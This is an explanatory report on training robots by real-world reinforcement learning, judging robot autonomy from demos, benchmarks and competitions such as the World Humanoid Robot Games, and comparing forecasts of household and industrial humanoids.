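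The theorem covers policies that compute one smooth action at a time from the current state. In Simchowitz and colleagues' simulations, a diffusion policy drifted less than one that simply copied the expert, and a diffusion policy that committed to four or eight actions at a time drifted even less. That may partly explain why VLA models, which output a stretch of movement at once, work as well as they do. Demonstrations that vary enough around the usual path also help. Without that variety, no method that learns only from demonstrations can rule out exponential growth in error if the system may be unstable, as a standing humanoid is. This limit also applies to RL that only reuses the expert's recordings, so the robot needs experience of its own.

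### How reliable each step has to be

Drift is one cause of failure, but long tasks would be demanding even if every step failed independently. If each of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p$, the whole task succeeds with probability $p^n$. Twenty steps at 99% each give

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$$

so a robot that almost never fails at any one step still fails at nearly one task in five. For the whole task to succeed 99% of the time, each step has to succeed about 99.95% of the time, which means cutting failures per step from one in 100 to one in 2,000.

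Retrying reduces this burden a great deal, provided the robot notices that it has failed. Suppose it gets one retry per step, the retry also works 99% of the time, and a failure that it doesn't notice ruins the task:

| Share of failures the robot notices | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Half | 90% |
| 90% | 98% |
| All | 99.8% |

To succeed 99% of the time overall, the robot has to notice about 96% of its failures. Noticing failures therefore matters as much as skill here, and may often be easier to improve. For example, a robot that can see its gripper is empty can try again, so its grasp doesn't need to be perfect.

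The table's assumption about retries is optimistic, though. A robot that missed a cup because it misjudged the cup's position may misjudge it again. If only half of all retries worked, the success rate would be just 90% even if the robot noticed every failure. Some failures, such as a smashed glass, also can't be retried.

Very high reliability is also slow to prove. A robot with a true failure rate of $f$ gets through $n$ independent trials without a failure with probability $(1-f)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that $f$ is below 0.1%, this probability has to be no more than 5% at $f = 0.001$:

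$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

The test requires about 3,000 consecutive trials without a failure, or about 4,700 trials if there is one failure. At 20 seconds per trial, 3,000 trials take 17 hours, but for a ten-minute chore they take three weeks of continuous running. The result also holds only for conditions like those in the test, so 3,000 successful trials with one mug are weak evidence that the robot can handle wine glasses reliably.

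### Practising one task

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), robot arms reached very high success rates by practising with RL in the real world. The method, HIL-SERL, is two years old, but its components also appear in newer systems. One task was to push a memory card into a motherboard, where slightly too much force tilts the card in the gripper and too little leaves it loose.

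The robot first needs a reward, but in the real world there is no simulator to check whether the card is in. Luo, Xu and colleagues trained a *success detector*, a small network that uses camera images to classify the task as complete or incomplete. They trained it on about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which took about five minutes to collect, and its accuracy was usually above 95%. They also added examples of the cases it got wrong. The policy received a reward of 1 when the detector classified the task as complete and 0 otherwise, with a small penalty for using the gripper in tasks that involved grasping.

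Next, a person recorded 20 to 30 demonstrations. The robot then practised while the person watched. When it got stuck or headed for trouble, the person briefly took over, using a device like a joystick. These corrections went into the same store as the demonstrations, and each update to the policy drew half its data from that store and half from the robot's practice. The person made corrections often at first and had stopped by the end.

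To learn from a reward that comes only at the end, the program estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$:

$$Q(s,a) \approx r + \gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the next state and $a'$ the policy's next action. The states just before success gain a high value first, then those before them, and so on back to the start. The discount $\gamma$ also makes faster success worth more. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, an action that leads to success in 50 steps is worth about 0.61, and one that leads to success in 100 steps is worth about 0.37.

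After each attempt, a scripted movement or a person reset the scene. Resetting was easier because the card counted as inserted just before its lock clicked shut, so the robot could pull it out again.

Most tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training, and fitting a flexible belt over two pulleys took six. The final policies succeeded in all 100 test trials on each of 12 tasks. Policies that copied people succeeded about 50% of the time on average, although on most tasks they had a similar number of corrections. They were also slower, averaging 9.6 seconds per attempt compared with 5.4 for RL. Without corrections, RL with 200 demonstrations succeeded only 48% of the time on the memory card task, and with neither demonstrations nor corrections it never succeeded.

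A hundred successes in a row show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%. The 1,200 trials together suggest that the average failure rate across the tasks is below about 0.25%. But each policy was trained for one task in one workspace, and Luo, Xu and colleagues did not test the policies in unstructured surroundings.

### Practice for a large model

A VLA model can do many tasks but has billions of parameters, so it is awkward to adjust by trial and error. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) introduces RECAP, a method developed at Physical Intelligence that turns trial-and-error learning back into a form of copying.

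The robot attempts a task many times, and people record whether each attempt succeeded. An expert watches some attempts and takes over when needed. A second network, the value function $V$, then learns to estimate from the camera images how many steps remain before success. Every step costs 1 and a failed attempt carries a large extra penalty, so a value of −400 means roughly 400 steps to go. The program judges each action by what happened over the following 50 steps, which is one second:

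$$A_t = \sum_{i=t}^{t+49} r_i + V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t)$$

If the value was −400 and is −320 a second later, the advantage is $-50 - 320 + 400 = 30$, so the robot is 30 steps ahead of schedule. If the robot has instead dropped the cup and the value is −450, the advantage is −100.

The program then labels the actions in the data as having a positive or negative advantage, always counting the expert's corrections as positive. The model trains on all of the actions, with the label as part of its instructions. When the robot works, its instructions specify a positive advantage, much as π0.7's specify top quality, so the model can learn from bad attempts without repeating them.

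Amin and colleagues report their robots' practice in attempts. To practice folding T-shirts and shorts, four robots together made 300 attempts in each of two rounds, without corrections. The attempts in a round took at most 17 robot-hours, because each was limited to 200 seconds. Throughput, the number of items folded successfully per hour, rose by 50%. For assembling cardboard boxes, each round consisted of 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections. Throughput fell after the first round but had doubled after the second.

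Practice more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate on espresso making and on a harder laundry task with many kinds of garment. Success exceeded 90% on every task except the harder laundry. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight, but not necessarily without failures. At 200 seconds a drink, it would make 234 drinks in that time, and a 95% success rate would mean about a dozen failures.

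The corrections alone would not have achieved this. Amin and colleagues point out that experts disrupt the robot's work when they take over, do so inconsistently, and can't teach subtle qualities such as speed this way. Once the robot folded shirts nearly as fast as the expert, it became hard to correct. Practice without corrections could still remove a particular fault. When Amin and colleagues counted a T-shirt as folded only if its collar faced up, two rounds of 600 attempts raised success to 97%.

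Engineers can also leave most of the large model unchanged and train a small policy on top of it. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues at Physical Intelligence (2026) compress the VLA model's internal signals into a short summary and train a small policy on that. After minutes to a few hours of practice, robots driving screws and plugging in cables did the hardest part of the job up to three times as fast. In *EXPO-FT*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) add a small policy that edits the large model's actions, and use it for tasks such as knocking a pool ball into a pocket. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) extends that method to account for the time a large network takes to compute, because objects such as a rolling ball keep moving in the meantime.

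### Practice in simulation instead

Practice on real robots is slow, so an alternative is to copy people first and then practise in a simulator. *REFINE-DP* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with the Booster T1 humanoid. One policy learned from demonstrations to plan the robot's walking and hand movements, and another turned those plans into joint targets. RL then improved both policies.

In simulation, RL raised the success rate from 50–70% to more than 90%, and 50 demonstrations followed by RL worked as well as about 1,000 demonstrations alone. On the real robot, success was 70% for picking up a box, 75% for opening a door and walking through, and 50% for a 40-second task that involved carrying the box to another table. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the true success rate for the last task could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Gu and colleagues attribute the drop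 from simulation to errors in locating objects and to feet that trembled and slid in ways the simulator had not reproduced.

Even so, the robot had learned to retry after a miss, which the table of retries shows is valuable. When it missed the door handle, it often shuffled closer and tried again, whereas the policy that had only copied people often got stuck.

*Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) replaces the simulator with a learned world model. RL raised average success on four real tasks from 43% to 75%, but the improvement was uneven. Success on a task with a cup rose from 33% to 83%, while success at pushing a T-shaped block into place reached only 49%. In both projects, imagined practice improved performance on real robots. Neither was nearly as reliable as HIL-SERL and RECAP, which used real practice, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

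### Three days of bottles

Humanoid's *KinetIQ Ascend*, a company write-up from June 2026, describes RL on two-armed robots that practised around the clock. Humanoid builds robots for factories and warehouses and is aiming for 99.9% success at human speed or faster. Its robots started from a VLA model that had copied teleoperators:

| Task | Practice | Success before and after | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
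| Pick a bottle from a cluttered tote and hand it over | about 3 days | 80% to 98% | up 85% |
| Lift a tote with both arms | about 4 days | 78% to 99% | 122 to 279 per hour |
| Move steel rings from a bin to a conveyor | about 5 days | 60% to 67% per grasp | 291 to 412 per hour |

With the rings, retrying made the robot more reliable but took extra time. A third of the grasps still failed after practice, but the robot tried again, so no operator had to step in during the tests.

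Humanoid used PPO, which Amin and colleagues had found to work poorly on the same kind of model. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Amin and colleagues applied PPO to stored attempts, many from older policies, whereas Humanoid's robots kept supplying the fresh attempts that PPO is designed for. PPO also requires the probability of each action, which is hard to calculate for a model that turns random numbers into a movement over several rounds. Humanoid solved this by adding a known amount of noise in one of those rounds, which also made the robot try new movements.

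Engineers made the ring and tote robots faster by speeding up the policy's movements in steps. In one run, a 25% increase in speed cut the average reward from about 0.8 to 0.4, because the world doesn't speed up with the policy. In the ring task, for example, the arm began to pull away before the gripper had closed. With practice the reward returned to 0.8, and the engineers raised the speed again. Going straight to 1.5 times the original speed made the policy fail so often that RL could not have recovered.

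Humanoid ran the old policy, from before RL, in about one attempt in ten as a comparison, a precaution that deserves wider use. In one training run the average reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75, but the old policy's reward rose just as much because something in the surroundings had made the task easier. Without the comparison, the engineers could have attributed the whole gain to RL.

Practice on bottles also raised throughput for objects the robot had not practised on, by 40% for snack cans and 13% for small soft bags. Both kinds of object had appeared in the original demonstrations, so they were not new to the robot. Humanoid explains the smaller gain on bags partly by the robot's good performance with them beforehand, and partly by their needing a different grasp, which the robot could not practise on bottles.

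Humanoid argues that it needs only more robot time and computing power to reach full reliability, because success on the real robot has so far risen along the same curve as in simulation, where the policy goes on to reach 100%. Failures have fallen by a factor of 10, but going from 98% to 99.9% success would mean cutting them by another factor of 20. The argument is weakest for these last failures, which may come from things the simulator leaves out, such as a worn gripper pad or a torn label. Humanoid could settle the question for bottles with 3,000 attempts, which would take 25 hours even if each one used the full 30 seconds allowed.

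### Who decides what counts as success

All these systems need someone to define success for each task. HIL-SERL trains a new success detector for each one. RECAP uses the same reward formula for every task, but people judge whether each attempt succeeded. Humanoid applied RL only to the picking stage of the ring task, partly because a program could score that stage automatically. It isn't clear what a program would check to score a task like "tidy the living room".

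Detectors also have to become more accurate as the robot improves. Suppose a robot succeeds in 980 of 1,000 attempts and a detector is right 95% of the time. The detector catches 19 of the 20 failures but also rejects 49 successes, so most of its rejections are wrong. Such a detector can hardly distinguish 98% reliability from 99.9%. HIL-SERL's policies did better than this example suggests, probably because the detector's mistakes came mostly from a few ambiguous views and could be fixed with extra examples. Counting a failure as a success is more dangerous than the reverse, because RL will train the robot to do whatever is counted as a success. Humanoid's bottle robot had a related fault. In some of its failed attempts, it reported a pick it had not made.

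A general way to judge a robot's performance would remove much of this work. *Large Reward Models* (2026) uses vision-language models to generate rewards for robots as they practise. This looks promising for chores with visible results, such as making a bed, but less so for tasks where success can't be seen, such as inserting a plug, which can look fully inserted without making electrical contact.

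### Supervision, damage and local gains

Human labor may be a bigger constraint than robot time. If a household robot needed three days of practice for each of 200 chores, that would take 600 robot-days, or a month with 20 robots. But someone also has to reset the task after every attempt, for example by putting a shirt back in the basket, judge the result and step in when things go wrong. Amin and colleagues list all three as work that people still have to do with their system.

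Practice also wears out robots. Humanoid describes collisions and large forces as routine. The robot's arms yield on contact, but once a joint reaches the end of its travel, the force goes straight into the structure. The robot therefore monitors the force at its wrist, and if the force gets too high, it stops and quickly retraces its last movements. This also ends the attempt, so the robot loses the chance of a reward and gradually learns to avoid hard contact. The wrist sensor gives fragile objects less protection, since a wine glass can break at forces far below those that harm an arm. Practice with such objects may have to happen in simulation or with cheap substitutes.

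RL can unintentionally change movements that the reward ignores. In long runs, the idle arm on Humanoid's robots drifted because the reward depended only on the task and nothing held the other joints in place. Eventually the robots began to oscillate. An extra training term fixed the problem by making each new stretch of movement begin where the last one left off.

How far the gains generalise is the least settled question. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises methods of this kind for making RL learn a whole task and for not explicitly handling changes in what the camera sees. The first criticism no longer applies in every case, since Humanoid's robot practised only the picking stage and the whole ring task got faster. The second is harder to dismiss because Humanoid tested its robots at fixed work stations. The best evidence from elsewhere comes from Amin and colleagues, whose robot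 folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

RL on real robots also mostly refines what the robot can already do. Amin and colleagues describe their method's exploration as largely greedy, meaning that the robot tries small variations on its current behaviour and relies on people to show it anything very different. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, RL worked well from a starting success rate of 50% to 70% but made little progress from random parameters, because the robot almost never received a reward. Figure's 56% success rate in unfamiliar homes is within that range, so practice might well make its robot dependable at beds and towels. But a robot that never gets the potato into the air fryer has no success to build on until someone demonstrates the task or talks it through the steps.

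## Autonomy in practice: demonstrations, tests and paid work

Most of the success rates so far come from developers testing their own robots. A customer also needs to know how much work a robot gets done in an ordinary week and how often a person has to help, which videos rarely show.

### Who is in control

A *scripted* robot repeats movements an engineer programmed, like a factory arm that welds the same joint thousands of times. A *teleoperated* robot carries out a person's decisions. A *supervised* robot acts by itself while a person watches and takes over when it gets stuck. An *autonomous* robot senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts without human control. One machine can work in all four ways on the same day. It might leave its charger by a script, tidy a room autonomously and call a remote operator when a drawer jams.

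Autonomy is separate from skill. A robot vacuum cleaner works without an operator but does only one job, while a teleoperated humanoid can do many jobs but relies on a person for almost every decision. The research firm SemiAnalysis therefore bases its levels of robot autonomy on two scales, agency and dexterity.

A demonstration shows that a robot did something at least once. In a test, someone sets the task and the scoring beforehand and counts the failures. Paid deployment shows that a customer finds the work worth the price, but it doesn't show that the robot is autonomous, since the supplier may have people helping it remotely.

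### What a video leaves out

In *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, the blogger Steve Newman (2026) advises readers to ignore demo videos. A video may show the only success in 100 attempts, or a scene arranged to avoid whatever the robot can't handle. Editing can also make the robot look faster and more reliable than it is.

An unreliable robot can look capable in a video that shows only its successful attempts. A robot that succeeds in one attempt out of ten has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. Someone could also have reset the scene at any cut in the video.

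Changes in a video's playback speed make it harder to tell how fast a robot works. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) found it hard to time a Skild robot putting earphones into their case because the playback speed kept changing. Videos of robots tidying bedrooms often ran at up to ten times normal speed. Remote control is harder to spot because the operator can stay out of view. Rivière and Denain judged that a video of NEO, 1X's home humanoid, watering plants did not appear to show autonomous work.

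Newman also lists abilities that a general-purpose robot will need, including manual dexterity, making sense of a cluttered scene, planning and replanning, and knowing the context of a job, such as where people keep the supplies. Newman suggests asking which of these a video demonstrates and which the scene doesn't require.

The list is useful for judging Tesla's video of its Optimus humanoid taking out the trash, which is evidence that the robot can do the last few seconds of the chore. Optimus picked up a full bag, opened the lid of an outdoor bin and dropped the bag in. It had to handle a soft object, but it didn't have to close the bag or pull it out of an indoor bin. It worked in a training warehouse, so it didn't have to make sense of household clutter. It also didn't have to find its way to the bin, which removed most of the planning.

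A long, uncut video is much better evidence. Figure released an hour-long one of a humanoid turning packages on a conveyor belt so that a scanner could read their barcodes. The robot handled boxes quickly and plastic packages more gently, recovered when it occasionally had difficulty, and was 95% accurate by Figure's count. But it was about four times slower than an average worker, and the video didn't include a test on new types of package.

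### Epoch AI's fourteen tasks

Rivière and Denain assessed 14 tasks in February 2026. They chose tasks that matter economically, use skills with other applications, and had enough public evidence to judge. For each one they looked at the best robot of any shape and reviewed what was known about its reliability, speed, cost and transfer, meaning how well it copes with new objects and places. They then placed the task in one of five classes:

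| Stage | Industrial | Household | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early research | Assemble IKEA furniture | Cook simple meals | |
| Significant limits in the lab | Connect cables inside a PC; insert small objects precisely | Water plants; clean a kitchen; take out the trash | |
| Validated in the lab | Sort packages on a conveyor | Fold basic laundry; tidy a bedroom | |
| Pilot deployment | | | Take a person through a building; deliver food |
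| Production deployment | Pick and place varied items | | Manoeuvre underwater |

Robots were already doing commercial work related to all three navigation tasks, but only one of the eleven industrial and household tasks had got beyond the laboratory. Navigation tolerates larger errors, since a robot can cross a room 10 cm off course without harm but can't be that far off when reaching for a glass. A robot that avoids touching things also has no contact forces to control, and navigation policies transfer more reliably from simulation to real robots.

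Warehouse picking is the exception in manipulation. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, takes items as varied as books and bags of sweets from storage shelves at close to human speed. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people. Neither is a humanoid, and both depend on how the site is arranged or staffed. Vulcan works in an area without people, and an employee has to move Stretch into position before it can start.

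The navigation results seem less complete on closer inspection. Autonomous wheelchairs carry passengers between floors at Narita Airport in Japan, but they may follow fixed routes. Wheeled delivery robots occasionally get stuck, sometimes in the middle of a road, and people monitor some navigation robots. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) treats self-driving vehicles as the main exception to robots' difficulties in unstructured places, because companies have deployed them at mass scale with promising early safety records.

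Rivière and Denain put the reliability of warehouse picking above 99% and possibly at 99.9%, but they base this on interviews with roboticists. For underwater robots, they found no official figures and inferred high reliability from years of commercial use. That inference is reasonable, though customers may keep using a robot that fails fairly often if the failures do little harm or a person can fix them quickly.

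The household evidence includes more actual counts. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success at folding T-shirts and shorts, and 75% on harder items such as jeans. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with 99.4% success and no human intervention. DYNA also reported folding over 200,000 towels for commercial customers in three months, with 99% passing quality checks. These are impressive runs on very uniform items. The napkin run averaged about 100 seconds per napkin, supposedly 60% of human speed. That implies a person would take a full minute per napkin, which is slow unless the fold was elaborate.

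**Speed.** Robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people to do a task. Rivière and Denain don't see this as the main obstacle, partly because a robot can work 20 hours a day. But the longer day only partly makes up the difference. In 20 hours, a robot that takes four times as long as a person does five hours' worth of human work. To match an eight-hour shift, it can take at most 2.5 times as long. The argument is stronger for homes, where it matters little if the towels take an hour while everyone is out.

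A Unitree G1 costs $13,500, NEO $20,000, Figure's humanoid $130,000, and Stretch an estimated $300,000 to $500,000. Rivière and Denain suggest that a $20,000 robot could pay for itself in about two years if it replaced a weekly cleaner who charges $175 a visit. For that, the robot would have to do nearly everything the cleaner does, and no robot had cleaned a whole kitchen from start to finish.

The index of job tasks in Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) suggests that robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for just 0.3% of job tasks. The first figure covers the abilities of many specialised machines, so it is consistent with Epoch's low ratings for homes, where one robot would have to do many different things in a setting that nobody designed for it.

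**Transfer.** Rivière and Denain consider transfer the main bottleneck because most demonstrations use a robot trained on one task in one place. For example, when Physical Intelligence's robot unlocked a door, it turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned that particular lock. Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, similarly said in Xinhua's *Humanoid robot games put real-world skills to the test* (2026) that, with enough data, success can approach 100% in controlled settings but can fall sharply when the object or the surroundings change.

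The ratings depend heavily on each task's definition. "Fold basic laundry" excludes buttoned shirts and allows a robot to take ten times as long as a person. "Cook simple meals" requires the robot to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations, which no robot had attempted. The table is therefore more useful for comparing navigation with manipulation than for ranking individual chores.

Figure's September test in 30 rented homes provided far better data on tidying in unfamiliar places than was available in February, but a 56% success rate is too low for a household product. Laundry also involves much more than folding. The engineer Wai-keung Fung wrote in The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (October 2026) that no robot could yet reliably handle the whole process, from carrying the basket to the machine to sorting, hanging and ironing.

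### Leaderboards

Epoch's assessment relies mostly on what companies chose to release. Independent tests avoid that problem, but they are expensive because each attempt needs a robot or a detailed simulator, and someone has to reset a real scene. To reduce the expense, RoboArena has volunteers run two policies and judge which did better, then uses the results to rate policies the way chess players are rated. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* explains that this takes fewer attempts than testing every policy on every task, and that varied tasks from many people make it harder to train a policy for the test.

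The system depends on volunteers reporting every result. According to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams that signed up to evaluate policies often left their assigned evaluations unfinished. Suppose two equally good policies each win 50 of 100 comparisons. If 20 of one policy's losses go unreported, its record becomes 50 wins and 30 losses, and it appears to be about 90 rating points better.

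Those points come from a formula in which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of winning:

$$\text{odds that A beats B} = 10^{(R_A - R_B)/400}$$

$R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) uses this scale for an index that combines several benchmarks. On 23 November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led with 2,051 points. π0, the best policy in the index in October 2024, had about 1,250. The 800-point difference means odds of about 100 to 1 in GPT-6.2 Astra's favor.

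GPT-6.2 Astra and the second-placed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, are general language models that control a robot by writing code. They overtook every model built specifically for robots. Their ratings are much higher than their coding ability predicts, and Playground suspects that their developers have begun training them for robot control. Playground has followed five benchmarks since January 2025. In August 2026, the best policy succeeded at least 80% of the time on a quarter of the benchmarks' tasks, up from 17% of tasks a year earlier. By November the share had reached 43%.

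Ratings compare policies but don't measure whether any of them is good enough to use. On the hardest tasks in RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark with real robots, the top language model fully succeeds in only one attempt in ten. Including failed attempts, each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in model use, so a single attempt takes about 3 minutes and costs roughly $11.50. Even if every attempt succeeded, the model would cost about $230 per hour, far more than most people earn for manual work.

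Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced a test in which a language model controls a simulated G1 in ten household and industrial tasks. The model practises each task five times and keeps only the notes and code it has written. It is then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. The test is a good measure of how much a model learned from a little practice, but a simulator can't show how the model would handle real contact.

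Success rates reported on their own need the same care as ratings. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) takes the 88% in its title from Stanford's AI Index. Figure's robot failed 44% of the time in unfamiliar homes, but Figure tested it on three chores it had been trained to do, and different chores could have produced a very different rate. The two rates therefore don't show that robots halved their failures between April and September.

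### The World Humanoid Robot Games

Newman values the World Humanoid Robot Games because companies can't easily show only their best attempts at a public event. The second Games took place in Beijing in August 2026, with 666 teams and 2,056 robots. Twenty-one of the 51 events simulated work in places such as homes, hotels and factories.

The robots' best 100-metre time fell from 21.50 seconds in 2025 to 8.64 seconds, nearly a second faster than Usain Bolt's record. Randolph (2026), in *The humanoid robot 'Olympics' is as ridiculous as it is impressive*, reports that most of the sprinters on the opening day failed to stop before hitting the padded wall at the end, and that one caught fire. Other robots collapsed when the starting pistol fired (Yicai Global, *Robots Break Human Records But Also Suffer Epic Fails*, 2026). Only one team finished the 4×100-metre relay, in which two large robots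 have to meet on a narrow track and pass a baton.

The household event was closer to what customers want. Tao (2026), in *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium*, describes 38 teams competing in a Beijing apartment for up to 300 points: 75 for tidying the living room, 100 for folding clothes, and 125 for washing and hanging laundry. Partway through, a voice told the robot to stop, bring in a parcel and then return to its chores. Unlike most demonstrations, this tested whether the robot could remember what it had been doing.

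Teams could use remote control, but it halved their score, and a single human intervention made the whole run count as remote. This rule rewards autonomy but makes the scores hard to interpret. A score of 120 could mean that an operator did 80% of the work through the robot, or that the robot did 40% alone. A medal is therefore good evidence of autonomy only if the mode of control is known.

Galbot was one of the winners, taking the home, restaurant and retail events. Its founder, Wang He, said the robot's run in the home event was fully autonomous and took more than 20 minutes (Zhang, Tao and Sun, 2026, *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on*). That is one of the best public results for a long series of chores. But the gold medal shows only that Galbot beat the other teams that day, and finding out how often its robot succeeds would take many more runs in many apartments.

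Firefighting was harder. Robots had 30 minutes to identify two hazardous materials, close three valves and put out a real fire with an extinguisher. Three of the 12 teams that competed on 16 August finished (Sun, 2026, *23 humanoid robot teams compete in firefighting missions at 2nd WHRG*). Rain and changing light interfered with the robots' vision. UniX AI's robot, one of the three that finished, needed two attempts to aim the extinguisher. Its engineers had allowed for three attempts and programmed it to stop once it detected white smoke, so it could detect a failed attempt and try again.

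The articles by Tao, Sun, and Zhang and colleagues appeared in Xinhua and the Global Times. Both are Chinese state media, and China promotes the Games heavily, so their reports of failure are more convincing than their enthusiasm about what the medals mean for industry.

Remote control was even more common at Beijing's humanoid half-marathon in April. Only 38% of the entries ran autonomously, Scientific American reported, and every robot ran on a rehearsed course with a support crew. One robot, Lightning, crashed into a barricade, and its handlers had to stand it up.

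### Humanoids with jobs

The humanoids that companies have put to work do much less varied tasks. Agility's Digit carries plastic bins in warehouses. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* reports that Figure's robots work on assembly lines and that UBTECH's Walker S2 lifts loads in factories and changes its own battery. The Chinese battery maker CATL has humanoids plugging connectors into battery packs, and claims they work at human speed with 99% reliability. That job is notable because the connectors hang from flexible cables, which are hard for robots to control. Tesla's trash demonstration showed a chore in a training area, so it is not evidence about productive factory work.

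Digit has one of the clearest records of paid work. New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)* (2026) reports that it has moved more than 100,000 totes for the logistics company GXO under a paid contract. The figure comes from a market research vendor, so it should be treated with some caution. It is also smaller than it sounds, because at 30 seconds per tote, one worker could move 100,000 totes in about 830 hours, or roughly five months of single shifts.

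Home robots are at an earlier stage. 1X offers NEO for $20,000, or $500 a month, but the price doesn't show what the robot can do without an operator. Remote help lets a robot finish jobs it would otherwise abandon, and the recordings can become training data. However, a stranger may be looking through cameras in someone's home, and the supplier has to pay that person.

How much this costs depends on the *intervention rate*, the number of times a robot needs help per hour. If each robot needs help $h$ times an hour for $m$ minutes, one operator can look after at most

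$$N = \frac{60}{h\,m}$$

robots. With four calls an hour of three minutes each, the limit is five robots. With one three-minute call per eight-hour shift, it is 160. In practice the numbers are lower, because calls can arrive at the same time. Two robots that both finish 99% of their jobs could therefore have very different running costs.

Published figures on how often robots need human help are scarce. DYNA's napkin run is an exception, with a reported count of zero interventions. Loki Robotics has run cleaning robots on campuses and in offices for over six months, in eight-hour shifts. The company says that many unusual situations required teleoperation, but Rivière and Denain found little public data on the robots' performance. Amazon's Vulcan also calls for help, which Rivière and Denain describe only as rare. Without an intervention rate, Loki's six months of operation don't show how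 much the robots depend on their operators.

Companies disclose more about sales. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, report that about 2,500 humanoids shipped in 2024 and give a projection of about 82,000 for 2026, a 33-fold increase. Shipments show that humanoids have become easier to make and that people want to buy them. They don't measure ability, because a robot that a university buys for research counts the same as one that works every day in a warehouse. Unitree is among the leaders in shipments, but Scientific American says its humanoids are mostly used for research or demonstrations. The number of robots at the Beijing Games, 2,056, is equal to more than four-fifths of the humanoids shipped worldwide in 2024.

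## The forecasts: what is predicted, by whom and for when

Many forecasts of robot capabilities are as hard to interpret as shipment figures. A forecast of robots "in homes by 2030" could refer to a prototype shown in a video, a product that relies on remote operators, or a robot that can do the housework unsupervised while its owners are abroad. These could arrive years apart, so forecast dates are comparable only if they refer to the same target.

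### Five targets

A laboratory demonstration is the easiest target because one success is enough. Robots have already demonstrated many household chores, including most of those in Holson's challenge.

A robot can go on sale with a price and a delivery date without being autonomous. In February 2026, a headline in Fortune's *Home robots* described a $20,000 humanoid that unloads dishwashers and waters plants but "still needs help". The Manifold market *Which Company will be the first to sell 100.000 humanoid robots capable* counts only robots that work with no human in the loop, and its creator ruled that 1X's NEO doesn't qualify because it is mostly remote controlled.

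Reliable autonomy in any home is much harder, and people define it differently. Sergey Levine wants to give a robot standing instructions, such as dinner at six and laundry on Saturdays, and have it carry on for six months or a year. Manifold's *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed before January 1st* sets a lower standard. The robot must do at least five kinds of chore in a variety of homes and take no more than about five times as long as a person. It can need human help with no more than 5% of chores, which is about once a week for a robot that does three chores a day.

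Profitable use depends on cost as well as ability, so it can come before general autonomy, as with Digit's work moving bins, or long after it. One trader on the Manifold question thought the first robot to qualify might cost $1 million to run.

Replacing most manual labour would also require an enormous number of robots. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* points out that production would take time to catch up even if robots became capable overnight. Tesla has designed its first Optimus line to build a million robots a year. If 100 million robots were needed to replace most manual labour, that line would take a century to build them.

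In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks estimates that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Mass adoption typically takes another 20 years or more for software and longer for hardware, and he estimates that a technology needs over 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the economy. He thinks people make bad predictions because they jump between these targets.

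### Predictions from people in the field

The best-known individual forecasts refer to several of these targets:

| Forecaster | Date of statement | Target | Predicted date | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | December 2026 | Optimus delivered to customers outside Tesla, for industrial work first | About the end of 2027 | Runs Tesla, which makes Optimus |
| Jensen Huang | March 2025 | Wide use of humanoids in factories | Before 2030 | Runs NVIDIA, which sells chips and software to robot makers |
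| Jensen Huang | January 2026 | Robots with human-level abilities | 2026 | As above |
| Sergey Levine | 2025 | A robot that runs a household by itself | 2030 (median) | Co-founded Physical Intelligence |
| Wang Xingxing | August 2026 | About 80% of tasks done in 80% of unfamiliar settings | 2028 to 2036 | Founded Unitree, which makes humanoids |
| Wang Xingxing | October 2026 | The same | 2027 to 2028 | As above |
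| Jonathan Hurst | 2026 | Useful work in homes | About 2036 | Agility Robotics sells humanoids to warehouses |
| Rodney Brooks | January 2018 | An expensive product that can get around almost any US home | Not before 2030 | Has founded several robot companies |
| Rodney Brooks | March 2025 | Usable robot hands still "pathetic" compared with human hands | Beyond 2036 | Now works on wheeled warehouse robots |

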